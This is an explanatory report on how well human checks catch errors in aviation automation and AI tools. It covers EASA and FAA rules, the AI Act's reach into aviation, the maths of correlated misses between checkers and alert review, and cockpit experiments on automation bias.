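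EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 for a three-month consultation and still described it as a proposal in September 2026. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general specifications in the first to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's rulemaking plan lists the regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers and aerodromes among those it may amend. The second proposal does not seem to have appeared. At the end of May 2026, the newest entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* was about aerodromes, and EASA's September overview mentions only the first AI proposal.

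### When a checked tool may not need qualification

Tool qualification means producing evidence that a tool is reliable enough for the work people depend on it to do. In its September 2026 overview, EASA argued that an AI tool might not need qualification if its users fully and independently verify its outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without such verification, EASA's position is that it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The overview is a conference paper and is not binding, and EASA expects each part of aviation to apply its own risk-based filter.

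The idea comes from software engineering. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that EASA and the FAA accept, developers must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output in the usual way. A program that generates code needs no qualification if engineers review and test its code as thoroughly as they would a colleague's. DO-178C sets out what that review and testing must cover, but a maintenance organisation has no comparable definition of "fully verified" for an AI tool that ranks engine alerts or searches for cracks.

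The argument is that a person will stop any error in the tool before it does harm. This holds only if the check is complete and independent, and the checker is able to detect the error.

A complete check covers everything the tool produces, including cases where it reports nothing. A log of all outputs, matched with a record of what people examined and for how long, would be evidence of such a check. For crack-detection software, the log must include the unmarked images. If the record shows that an inspector opened all 950 of them in four minutes, the inspector did not check every part.

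To show that a check is independent, an organisation would have to trace the source of the checker's evidence. If an engineer confirms a vibration alert from a graph that the same software drew using the same sensor, a loose sensor will distort both the alert and the graph. Time-stamped records could also show that an inspector recorded a finding before opening the image that the software had marked.

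The ability to detect errors needs a direct test, in which supervisors plant known faults or wrong outputs and count how many the checkers find. Such tests have to be larger than one might expect. Suppose a checker misses each planted fault with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of finding all *n* faults is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves reasonably possible, at 95% confidence:

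(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

An inspector who finds all 30 planted cracks could therefore still be missing almost one in ten. To lower that limit to one in a hundred, the organisation would need about 300 planted cracks without a miss. The result applies only to the kinds of crack in the test. If planted cracks appear much more often than real ones, inspectors may search harder than they would on an ordinary night.

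Under existing certification guidance for large aeroplanes, a manufacturer that relies on a pilot or mechanic to respond to a failure in its safety assessment should verify that the system indicates the failure, that the person will recognise the indication, and that they can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. An operator who wants to avoid qualifying an AI tool would be making the same kind of claim about a person, so it is reasonable to ask for the same kind of evidence.

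EASA's position works best for outputs that are easier to check than to produce. If a language model drafts a task card from the maintenance manual, an engineer can compare every line with the manual, though they must also look for steps the draft leaves out. The position works much less well for image-screening tools, because fully checking the images they leave unmarked takes up most of the time saved. Forecasts are even harder to check. An engineer can check the data behind a prediction that a pump will last another 400 hours, but nobody can verify the prediction itself when the engineer has to decide whether to replace the pump. Image-screening and forecasting tools will usually need to be qualified, or used only where their errors can do little harm.

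### How the AI Act reaches aviation

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

These duties reach aircraft manufacturers only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law. When the European Commission writes detailed aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, "shall be taken into account" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Council of the EU (2026) explains that the Commission must do this in light of aviation's technical and regulatory specifics, without interfering with the sector's existing authorities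 and approval procedures. A pilot or mechanic would therefore encounter Article 14 as part of an aviation rule, and EASA's specifications are meant to supply the technical content.

The original Article 108 left out some parts of aviation law, and an amending act corrected this in July 2026. The agreed draft of that act, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), added the clause to seven more articles, including those on aircrew and air operations. This matters for human checks because the rules on crew training and procedures determine whether a pilot knows when to press an override button that a designer has provided. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice from the law firm Cuatrecasas, the act was published on 24 July, with entry into force three days later.

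The same amending act moved the start of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The timing for aviation depends more on when the Commission adopts aviation-specific rules, which depends on EASA's second proposal. The agreed draft would also soften the AI Act's general training duty, requiring organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it rather than ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

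In the agreed draft, the Council of the EU limits the term "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. This excludes systems meant only for user assistance, efficiency or convenience, even if they are part of a product that safety law covers. A developer could therefore describe a predictive-maintenance tool as a way to avoid cancelled flights and argue that Article 108 does not apply. That might be fair if the tool only adds alerts to the normal inspections. But if an airline postpones an inspection because the tool has raised no alert, a fault it misses becomes a safety problem, however the developer described the tool.

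### The American approach

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance has no counterpart to EASA's levels. It mainly distinguishes learned AI, which developers freeze before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. The FAA prefers to work within existing aviation rules, begin with lower-risk uses and learn from individual projects. It also advises against describing AI systems as if they were people, because a tool can't take responsibility for its results. Calling Proxima, EASA's hypothetical virtual co-pilot, a member of the crew would probably go against that advice.

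The FAA's existing rules already set requirements for the human check. Its design rules for large aeroplanes, like EASA's, require equipment used by the crew to behave in a way that is predictable and unambiguous to them. The equipment must also let them intervene and, as far as practicable, manage their own errors. A conventional autopilot can meet these requirements with clear mode displays and training. Predictability is harder to show for a neural network whose answer may change when an image is slightly darker, and the applicant would have to agree with the FAA on what evidence is sufficient.

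The two agencies may end up closer than their documents suggest. Both start with models that do not learn in service, and both look to industry standards for the technical detail. With EASA's levels, an applicant has an earlier idea of what the agency will ask about the person's role. The FAA avoids fixing categories before anyone has much experience with the products, but an airline must wait for individual approvals to learn how much the agency will expect from its pilots.

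### Inspection and release to service

The binding duties in maintenance apply to mechanics' work, whatever software they use. European rules define critical maintenance tasks as those in which an error while assembling or disturbing a part could directly endanger the flight. After such a task, the organisation must use a method of catching errors, usually an independent inspection by a qualified person who did not do the work. For example, if a mechanic has reconnected a flight-control cable, the second person checks that the parts are locked and that the control moves freely, fully and in the right direction. If unforeseen circumstances leave only one qualified person available, that person may reinspect their own work, although this is not an independent check. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-12 (B)* (2025) would revise the guidance on these tasks, along with other maintenance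 texts.

In the United States, airlines must list their required inspection items, which include at least the work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts. Nobody may perform a required inspection on their own work. The airline must also keep inspection separate from the rest of maintenance, and a maintenance supervisor cannot overrule an inspector's decision. This separation can still fail, as it did before a commuter airliner crashed at Charlotte in 2003.

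Release to service comes after these inspections. In Europe, authorised certifying staff sign the release once they have verified that the organisation did the ordered work properly, provided they know of nothing that would endanger the flight. An American airline's airworthiness release similarly confirms that the work followed the airline's manual, that authorised people completed the required inspections, and that no known condition makes the aircraft unairworthy. Both systems require people to carry out the inspections and sign the release, so software can show an inspector where to look but can't replace the inspector.

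Both systems also define independence in relation to the maintenance work, not the software. Suppose a mechanic repairs a composite rudder and uses image software to confirm that no damage remains. An inspector who took no part in the repair then reads the software's report and agrees. The inspector is independent of the mechanic, as the rules require, but both relied on the same software, so the second signature adds very little if the software missed a separated layer.

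## How much a second check can add

Suppose a mechanic misses one crack in ten, and so does the inspector who examines the same parts afterwards. If the cracks the mechanic misses are no harder for the inspector to find than any others, the two rates multiply and one crack in a hundred gets past both. If both people rely on the same image software, they will tend to miss the same cracks, so the second check adds less.

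### The chance that both miss

Let m₁ be the mechanic's miss rate and m₂ the inspector's. For each crack, let X₁ be 1 if the mechanic misses it and 0 otherwise, and define X₂ in the same way for the inspector. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is the correlation *r* multiplied by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability *m* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). Therefore:

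P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If the misses are independent, *r* is zero and the joint rate is m₁m₂, which is 1% when both miss rates are 10%. If *r* is 0.3, the formula adds 0.3 × 9%, and the joint rate becomes 3.7%. Out of 1,000 cracks, the mechanic misses 100, and the inspector finds 63 of those instead of the 90 expected if the misses were independent.

The same correlation can be more damaging when the miss rates differ. If the mechanic misses 1% of cracks and the inspector 10%, an *r* of about 0.3 means the inspector misses every crack the mechanic missed, so the second check adds nothing.

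Two checkers can make correlated errors even if they never speak, because some cracks are harder to see than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled a similar problem in programs that separate teams write to do the same job. Suppose 90% of cracks are easy and each checker misses 5% of those, while 10% are hard and each checker misses 55%. Each checker still misses 10% overall. But both miss 0.25% of the easy cracks and about 30% of the hard ones, so the joint rate is 3.25%, equivalent to an *r* of 0.25. In general, if both checkers find the same cracks difficult, the joint rate is m² plus the variance of the miss probability from crack to crack. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, the more the difficulty varies, the less a second version of the program helps.

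Using a different method for the second check helps if the cracks that are hard to detect with it are not the same ones that are hard to detect with the first. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that developing programs by diverse methods reduces the chance that they fail together. Similarly, an ultrasonic test may find a crack under paint that two visual inspectors would both miss. If the hard cases for one method are easy for the other, *r* can be negative, and the pair then misses fewer cracks than two independent checks would.

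A person and a machine-learning model may also complement each other. In an image-classification test outside aviation, *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reported a best possible accuracy of 95.8% for one human–machine pair, compared with 81.9% for the person alone. No pair of machines had such a high limit. Reaching this limit would require always choosing the right answer when either member has it, which no real reviewer can do. The assumption that errors are independent is easiest to defend for easy images, where human mistakes are rare and scattered, according to *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026). It can fail if something in the images, such as glare, misleads both the person and the model.

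#### Finding a value for the correlation

For over four decades, nuclear engineers have taken rough values for this kind of dependence from the 1983 handbook of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine its equations into one:

P(second task fails, given that the first failed) = a + (1 − a)k

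Here *k* is the second task's failure probability on its own, and *a* is the degree of dependence. For two checks with equal miss rates, *a* is the same as *r*. THERP's intermediate levels set *a* at 5%, 14.3% or 50%. At these levels, two checkers who each miss 10% of errors would both miss about 1.5%, 2.3% or 5.5% of them. The handbook documents no technical basis for these values.

Yang and Park's estimates of *a*, based on students' errors on a simplified nuclear simulator, range from 20% to 100%. These estimates are preliminary and probably too high. In each pair of tasks that Yang and Park analysed, only one or two students failed both. They also set *k* at one in a thousand, although between 6% and 33% of the students failed the first task in each pair. The same student did both tasks, so the experiment did not test a check by a second person. It also did not test a check on an AI aid.

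Aviation regulators avoid such estimates. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's guidance on safety assessment for large aeroplanes, says it is not feasible to quantify the probability of crew or maintenance errors. Instead, specialists review the crew's expected response. If they find it realistic, the manufacturer may assume it will succeed. If they don't, the manufacturer must change the task or the system. The guidance also treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. An airline could sensibly apply the same rule to people, counting two signatures as one check unless it can show that the signers used separate evidence.

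Even where observers have measured how often crews trap errors, *r* may still be a guess. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing ways to organise a check than for predicting how many errors will get through.

### Reviewing a machine's alerts

Many reviewers see only what the machine has flagged. Suppose a health-monitoring system covers 100,000 flights, 100 of which have a real fault. If it detects 95% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy flights, it produces 95 true alerts and 999 false ones. Only about 9% of the alerts are real, because healthy flights outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1.

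An engineer now reviews every alert, accepting 90% of the true ones and rejecting 90% of the false ones. On average, 85.5 true alerts and 99.9 false ones remain, so the share of true alerts rises to about 46%. Mechanics have about 185 alerts to investigate instead of 1,094. However, detected faults fall from 95 to 85.5. Missed faults rise from 5 to 14.5, because the engineer rejects an average of 9.5 true alerts and never sees the five faults the system missed.

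The engineer has prevented about 899 unnecessary inspections and dismissed 9.5 real faults, or about one fault for every 95 inspections prevented. If a missed fault is worse than 95 unnecessary inspections, the operator should inspect after every alert. The review may well be worthwhile for a cabin fan, but alerts about a cracked helicopter gear need either a more cautious reviewer or an inspection every time.

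*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) describes a similar hypothetical case for air cargo. A scanner checks 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives, and raises 590 alarms, 90 of them real. A more expensive second system then examines only those 590 items. The share of alarms that are real rises from 15% to 81%, while the number of threats found falls only from 90 to 88, because the second system recognises 98% of the threats it receives. However, it cannot find the ten that the scanner missed. Cazares leaves it to programme managers to decide whether those ten misses are acceptable.

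### A veto and an independent search

The engineer in the alert example has a veto, meaning they can stop an alert but not add one. If the machine detects a share *d* of the faults and the engineer accepts a share *h* of the true alerts, together they find a share *d* × *h* of the faults. This can't be more than the machine finds alone, and it can't be more than *h*, so even with a perfect machine this engineer would find only 90 faults out of 100.

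In an independent search, the engineer looks for faults on every flight, using separate evidence and without seeing the machine's alerts. Mechanics investigate if either the machine or the engineer reports a fault. If the engineer again finds 90% of faults, and the misses are independent, 5% × 10% of faults, or 0.5 in 100, get past both. With an *r* of 0.3 between their misses, about 2.5 in 100 get past both, half as many as the machine misses alone.

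The search costs far more, however. Suppose the engineer wrongly suspects 10% of healthy flights, the same error rate as in the review:

| Arrangement | Real faults found, of 100 | False alerts to investigate | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Machine with an engineer's veto | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |
| Machine and an independent search | 99.5 | 10,889 | 0.9% |

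An error rate that is tolerable when a person reviews 1,094 alerts would produce too many false alarms when a person searches 100,000 flights. An independent search is therefore practical only if it rarely raises false alarms or covers a small number of critical items. Comparing an FMS route with the clearance meets both conditions, because the route is short and the pilot has an exact answer to check it against. So does an independent inspection of a flight-control cable, which covers one job and has clear criteria. Searching every flight's vibration data by eye meets neither condition.

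### Where to set the limit

An operator that wants fewer false alarms can also raise the machine's alert limit without involving a reviewer. Signal detection theory describes the effect using two properties of a detector. Its sensitivity is how well it can tell a fault from normal variation, and its criterion is how much evidence it needs before it reports a fault.

In the simplest version, vibration readings from healthy gearboxes form a bell curve, and readings from faulty ones form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations. The criterion *c* is the alert limit, measured from the centre of the healthy curve. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, then:

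Detection rate = Φ(d′ − c)

False-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

Moving the limit to the right reduces false alarms but increases misses, because the curves overlap. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible limit gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Simon (2010), in *A Three-Dimensional Receiver Operator Characteristic Surface Diagnostic Metric*, notes that the area under this curve measures fault detection independently of the chosen limit. The FAA asks designers of failure monitors to maximise detection while minimising false indications. Changing the limit can't achieve both, but better sensors or analysis can, because they increase d′.

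The alert example implies a limit of about 2.33 and a d′ of about 3.97. Raising the limit to 3.09 would cut the false alarms from 999 to about 100, the same number that remained after the engineer's review. The machine would then detect 81 faults, compared with 85.5 under the review. On these assumptions, the engineer's review catches only four or five more faults than raising the limit would. An operator should make this comparison before crediting a reviewer with the whole reduction in false alarms.

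The best criterion depends on how common faults are and on the cost of each error. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the standard rule for people and automation. If *p* is the chance of a fault before the reviewer looks at new evidence, the reviewer should act when the evidence is at least β\* times as likely from a faulty gearbox as from a healthy one:

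β\* = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)

Suppose a missed fault is as bad as 200 unnecessary inspections. After an alert, *p* is about 9% and β\* is about 0.05, so the engineer should order an inspection unless the evidence is some 19 times as likely from a healthy gearbox. On flights without an alert, only about one in 20,000 has a fault, so β\* is about 99 and the engineer would need strong evidence of a fault to act. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) also concludes that the best use of an alerting system requires two human criteria, one after an alert and another when there is none. The reviewer's 90% acceptance rate therefore depends on the criterion they choose as well as their skill. A more lenient reviewer could catch some of the 9.5 dismissed faults but would order more inspections.

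Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, note that signal detection theory can describe a person, a machine or the two together on the same scale. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied it to people working with preprogrammed alerting systems, including on flight decks. Separating sensitivity from criterion is just as useful for newer aids. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the way an AI aid presents its advice can change people's criterion, or how much evidence they require, even when their overall accuracy stays the same, and that experts are also susceptible. Inspectors in a hangar might make the same number of wrong decisions with two image aids, but miss cracks with one and reject sound parts with the other.

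### A correct check that comes too late

A check has no safety value if the person finishes it after the last chance to act. Sherry (2025) compares the time an operator needs for a procedure with the time the situation allows. Both times vary between occasions, even for the same person and procedure. The probability of failure to complete is the proportion of attempts that finish too late, and Sherry considers it acceptable below 0.1%.

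A crew that has enough time on average can still be too late in some cases. Suppose a crew needs an average of 40 seconds to notice and correct a wrong descent path, and the path becomes dangerous after an average of 60 seconds. If each time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and the two are independent, the crew will be late about 8% of the time. Meeting Sherry's limit would require increasing the average margin from 20 seconds to about 44. With the 20-second margin, a pilot who recognises 90% of such errors would correct only about 83% in time, so the miss rate to use in the joint formula is 17%, not 10%.

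The FAA accordingly expects a warning that needs immediate action to come while the aircraft and crew can still prevent the accident.

Maintenance staff usually have longer to check, but their check can still come too late. If a helicopter flies eight hours a day and one of its gears will fail after another 24 flight hours, the gear will fail in three days. A laboratory oil analysis that takes four days will be a day late, even if its result is correct. The operator can avoid the risk by grounding the helicopter until the result arrives, but this causes delay and costs money.

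### When the machine changes the checker

The calculations so far treat a person's miss rate as fixed, but people may search differently when a machine helps them. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled people reading X-ray films for cancer with a computer aid. They met difficulties of this kind and found that the human part of such a system creates particular problems for prediction.

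Suppose an inspector working alone misses 10% of cracks. The company adds image software that misses 30%, and the inspector, expecting the software to help, now misses 40%. Even if their errors are independent, both miss the same 12% of cracks, which is worse than the inspector did alone. If the software missed only 5%, both would miss just 2%, a clear improvement even with the inspector still missing 40%. But an inspector who stops looking at unmarked images can only reject the software's marks, not find cracks in the images it left unmarked.

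False alarms can also change behaviour. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task similar to flying while a simulated alert warned them of possible traffic conflicts. As false alerts became more common, the students complied with alerts less but did better at the task. Cazares recounts that controllers at Los Angeles airport turned off a radar system's audible alert after a false alarm in 2006. Two days later, a turboprop taking off narrowly missed a regional jet. The sound might not have prevented the near miss, but reviewers can't accept 90% of true alerts if they have silenced them.

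Attention, motivation and training also affect whether people notice the relevant signs, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), and inspectors may behave differently when faults are rare. The alert example also gives each fault only one chance of detection, whereas a growing crack may trigger alerts on several flights and give the engineer more chances to recognise it. Those chances are not independent, because an engineer who blamed a loose sensor for the first alert may do the same for the next.

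## Cockpit experiments

The calculations in the last section assumed a rate at which people miss errors. Researchers try to measure that rate in cockpit experiments by planting an error in a simulated flight, then recording whether the pilot notices it, how long that takes and where the pilot was looking. These experiments measure error detection, attention or decision time, not accidents. Nearly all concern rule-based automation, but one tests a simulated AI aid that helps pilots choose an airport when they can't reach their destination.

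### Monitoring alongside other tasks

Pilots usually have other work to do while they monitor automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how other work affects the monitoring of rule-based automation. They gave 40 people four 30-minute sessions on a PC flight simulation. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves.

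For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. This group included people whose routine always detected a low share of malfunctions, so it is hard to explain the result as reasonable reliance on a reliable routine.

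When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and changes in the routine's reliability made no difference. This is evidence that vigilance decline alone does not explain the poor detection. That tendency to miss more signals the longer a watch lasts, seen in the wartime radar operators, should also have affected participants who only monitored. Competition between tasks is a better explanation, because steering and fuel management needed constant attention while the automated task seemed to need none.

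Both problems can occur on the same flight. In a long, quiet cruise, the length of the watch is probably the greater danger. In a descent, the pilot monitoring also talks to air traffic control, reads checklists and sets the flaps, all of which take attention away from the FMS. A manufacturer that tests a pilot's check when the pilot has no other work to do will therefore probably overestimate how well the check works.

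### Omission and commission errors

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment on automation bias by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. They divided 80 student volunteers into two groups in a basic flight simulator and gave one group an automated aid. The students who relied on the flight instruments alone responded to events far more often than those with the aid. The comparison group is valuable because it shows how many events people miss without an aid. However, the participants were students, and airline pilots have much more practice checking instruments.

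*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested pilots of "glass cockpits", which have electronic displays and extensive rule-based automation. The pilots flew scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

The researchers also varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, but this had no significant effect. In a later analysis, pilots who said they felt responsible for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to compare it with other evidence, and they made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may lead to better checking. But careful pilots may also tend to describe themselves as responsible, or pilots may have felt more responsible after a session that had gone well. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers did not control which pilots felt responsible.

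Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" evidence they had expected but that was not there. For example, a pilot who shut down an engine after a false warning might sincerely recall an abnormal gauge reading that never appeared. An interview after the flight is therefore weak evidence that someone made a check. Eye trackers avoid this problem because they record, many times a second, where a person is looking.

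### Where pilots look

In one eye-tracking study, 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew a one-hour scenario in a full-mission simulator, which reproduces the work of a complete airline flight. The scenario included difficult events involving the autopilot and the flight management system (FMS), both of which are rule-based. The researchers compared the pilots' actions and eye movements with what they understood about the automation.

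The pilots monitored basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, much more than the displays that show what the automation is set to do. They often failed to verify a mode after selecting it by hand or to notice when the automation changed modes by itself. In other cases, they saw the new mode but did not work out how it would affect the aircraft's behaviour. The researchers attributed these failures partly to displays that made the automation's state hard to see and partly to pilots' incomplete knowledge of complex modes. Pilots who check the mode displays more often will catch more changes only if they also know what each mode will do next.

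#### Glances at the mode display

In *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, Dill and Young recorded how often pilots looked at the mode display during more than 230 simulated approaches to Memphis. Ten two-pilot airline crews flew the approaches in a NASA simulator with a cockpit similar to a Boeing 787's. On average, the pilot flying looked at the display once every 9.5 seconds and the pilot monitoring once every 4.1 seconds. Most glances lasted less than three seconds.

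From these figures, the pilots appear to have scanned diligently, but they looked at the display slightly less than usual in the five seconds before and after a mode change. A pilot monitoring who glanced at it every four seconds would usually see the new mode soon after it appeared, but would have to remember the old one to recognise the change. Dill and Young concluded that pilots could easily miss a change, although they observed no significant effect on the safety of these simulated flights. Their eye-tracking comparison covers only where the pilots looked around the time of each change, so it does not show how many changes they failed to notice.

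#### Two pilots looking at the same things

Having two pilots helps most if they divide the displays between them. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, studied this with 17 Boeing 737 crews in a full-motion simulator. Each crew flew four segments, with the autopilot on and off, and the pilots swapped roles. Jarvis compared how long the pilots looked at the attitude indicator, which shows the aircraft's pitch and bank, and the horizontal situation indicator, which shows its heading and course.

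| Pilot and instrument | Mean viewing time, autopilot off | Mean viewing time, autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying, attitude indicator | 212.8 s | 47.8 s |
| Pilot monitoring, attitude indicator | 58.5 s | 39.8 s |
| Pilot flying, horizontal situation indicator | 18.0 s | 52.5 s |
| Pilot monitoring, horizontal situation indicator | 36.4 s | 50.5 s |

The pilot flying understandably looked less at the attitude indicator when the autopilot was controlling pitch and bank. The pilot monitoring did not compensate for this and also looked at it less, by about a third. Both pilots shifted their attention to navigation and would have been more likely to miss the aircraft starting to bank slowly.

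Parallel monitoring could plausibly make *r*, the correlation between the pilots' misses in the formula for two checkers, positive. The viewing times can't be used to estimate *r* because they don't show which errors each pilot missed. Jarvis suggests that some accidents blamed on inadequate monitoring may really be cases of parallel monitoring. In those cases, telling each pilot to monitor more would do little good if both looked more at the same instrument.

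#### Choosing the right display

*Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, a NASA study by Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, compared the gaze of pilots who caught an error with that of pilots who missed it. In an airline's Boeing 737 simulator, 19 first officers acted as the pilot monitoring. They did not know that the captain beside them was working for the researchers and would make mistakes on purpose. Over four descents, they faced 15 challenges, such as a clearance that was hard to meet or a captain who selected the wrong mode. Eye-tracking records were usable for 17 of the 19 first officers.

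The airline's instructors wanted to know whether the flight director, a set of steering cues on the main flight display, distracts the pilot monitoring. They expected it to hold the pilot's gaze, but on the final approach the pilots looked at the main display less with the flight director on (41% of the time) than with it off (49%). If the flight director had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about one in 18 such experiments (*p* = 0.056). The study therefore does not support the instructors' theory, but it is not firm evidence for the opposite either.

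Zaal and colleagues examined four of the challenges in detail. In one, air traffic control offered a shortcut that left less distance in which to descend and slow down before a waypoint. In another, the captain asked for the flaps at about 190 knots, above the 170-knot limit for that setting. The pilots who failed this challenge moved the flap lever immediately, while those who succeeded had noticed the speed and either waited or spoke up.

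Successful pilots appeared to move their attention to whichever display showed the problem. They looked mostly at the navigation display when an altitude limit at a waypoint was hard to meet, and mostly at the main flight display when the flap speed mattered. Unsuccessful pilots divided their attention similarly in both cases. This is a plausible account of good monitoring, but the researchers did not test it statistically, and on some challenges few pilots failed. Several of the planted errors came from the captain or air traffic control, so the study is better evidence of how pilots check a flight path and a colleague than of how they check a computer's output.

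### Looking without noticing

Eye tracking can show that a pilot looked at a display but not that the pilot took in what it showed. In 27 or 28 of Dill and Young's simulated approaches (the paper gives both totals), for example, another aircraft came dangerously close ahead. The navigation display showed it, but in 13 flights neither pilot commented on the conflict as it developed. In seven of those flights, the crew dealt with the conflict only below 450 feet, and in the other six they never mentioned it.

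During the conflicts, at least one pilot was looking at the display about 27% of the time, much the same as on the rest of the flight, and the average look lasted 3.5 to 4 seconds. Dill and Young describe the failure to notice the conflicts as apparent inattentional blindness, which means missing something unexpected in plain view while attending to something else. A pilot using the navigation display to keep the right distance from the aircraft ahead may look straight at another aircraft's symbol without noticing that it is getting closer.

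Whether crews noticed a conflict also depended heavily on how it developed. According to the paper's list of flights, crews noticed nine of the ten conflicts that began early, near the point where the approach paths merged, but only one of the seven in which the other aircraft turned quickly across their path. A general shortage of attention does not explain such a wide gap. Some crews may have taken the other aircraft for a quirk of the simulation, and others may have expected an alert to warn them of any real danger.

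#### Why expertise does not remove the problem

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes missed automation failures to the way people divide limited attention between tasks. If an automated task seldom goes wrong, a person can give it less attention and do other work better, usually without any bad result. Each uneventful flight then seems to confirm that this was reasonable. When the automation does fail, the person may not look at the relevant display, or may look without paying enough attention to notice the problem.

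This explains how the same habit can lead to both omission and commission errors. A pilot who pays little attention to the engine gauges will miss a fault that triggers no warning. If a diagnostic aid then names the wrong engine, the same pilot may follow its advice because they never considered the contradictory gauge reading.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Experts understand the readings better, but they still can't attend to everything at once. They have also usually seen the automation work correctly many more times than beginners have. A pilot whose FMS has managed a thousand descents without an error has good reason to trust it, but that trust can lead the pilot to miss its first error.

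The review's claims about automation bias go further: it can affect teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions cannot prevent it. The second claim is a strong one. In the 1998 experiment, pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors, so people exposed to the same automation are not equally vulnerable. The 1993 experiment also shows that changing the automation's behaviour can change how well people monitor it. A safer reading is that telling pilots to be careful is not enough, but other kinds of training may still help, a possibility later trials have tested.

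### Flying by hand and on autopilot

Evidence is mixed on whether people detect problems sooner when they fly an aircraft themselves than when they watch automation fly it. In older experiments, people who controlled a simple tracking task noticed a change in how it responded sooner than people who only watched. But in a simulator of large jets, pilots who were not flying by hand noticed unwanted changes in heading and pitch sooner than those who were. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this more complex task left the pilots flying by hand with less attention to spare.

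An autopilot can also hide a problem while working as designed. *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (van den Eijkel, 2023), an earlier thesis on the same experiment, explains how this can happen when one engine gradually loses power. The aircraft starts to roll towards that engine, but the autopilot steers the other way and keeps the wings nearly level, so the pilot does not see or feel the roll that would have revealed the failure. If the autopilot then reaches the limit of its control, or the pilot disconnects it, the aircraft may roll suddenly. FAA guidance for small aeroplanes advises pilots to consider not using the autopilot when ice is visible on the aircraft, because the autopilot may hide changes they would otherwise feel through the controls.

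The experiment tested this with 20 licensed pilots in a moving simulator of a Piper Seneca, a small twin-engine aircraft with conventional, rule-based automation. Each pilot faced a gradual engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. The researchers told them the purpose was to judge the simulator's realism, and mixed in four other flights to make the problems less predictable.

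Pilots detected the engine failure about as quickly on autopilot (20.4 seconds on average) as when flying by hand (20.8 seconds, *p* = 0.888). When flying by hand, 13 of the 20 first noticed the aircraft's movement. The autopilot removed that cue, and 13 pilots using it first noticed the drop on an engine gauge, perhaps because they had more time to scan the instruments.

The displays gave no clear sign of icing. Pilots detected it after an average of 77.7 seconds on autopilot and 69.8 seconds when flying by hand, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.058). More importantly, eight pilots noticed the problem on autopilot only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Those two had apparently been correcting for the ice without realising it, so a pilot, like an autopilot, can mask a problem.

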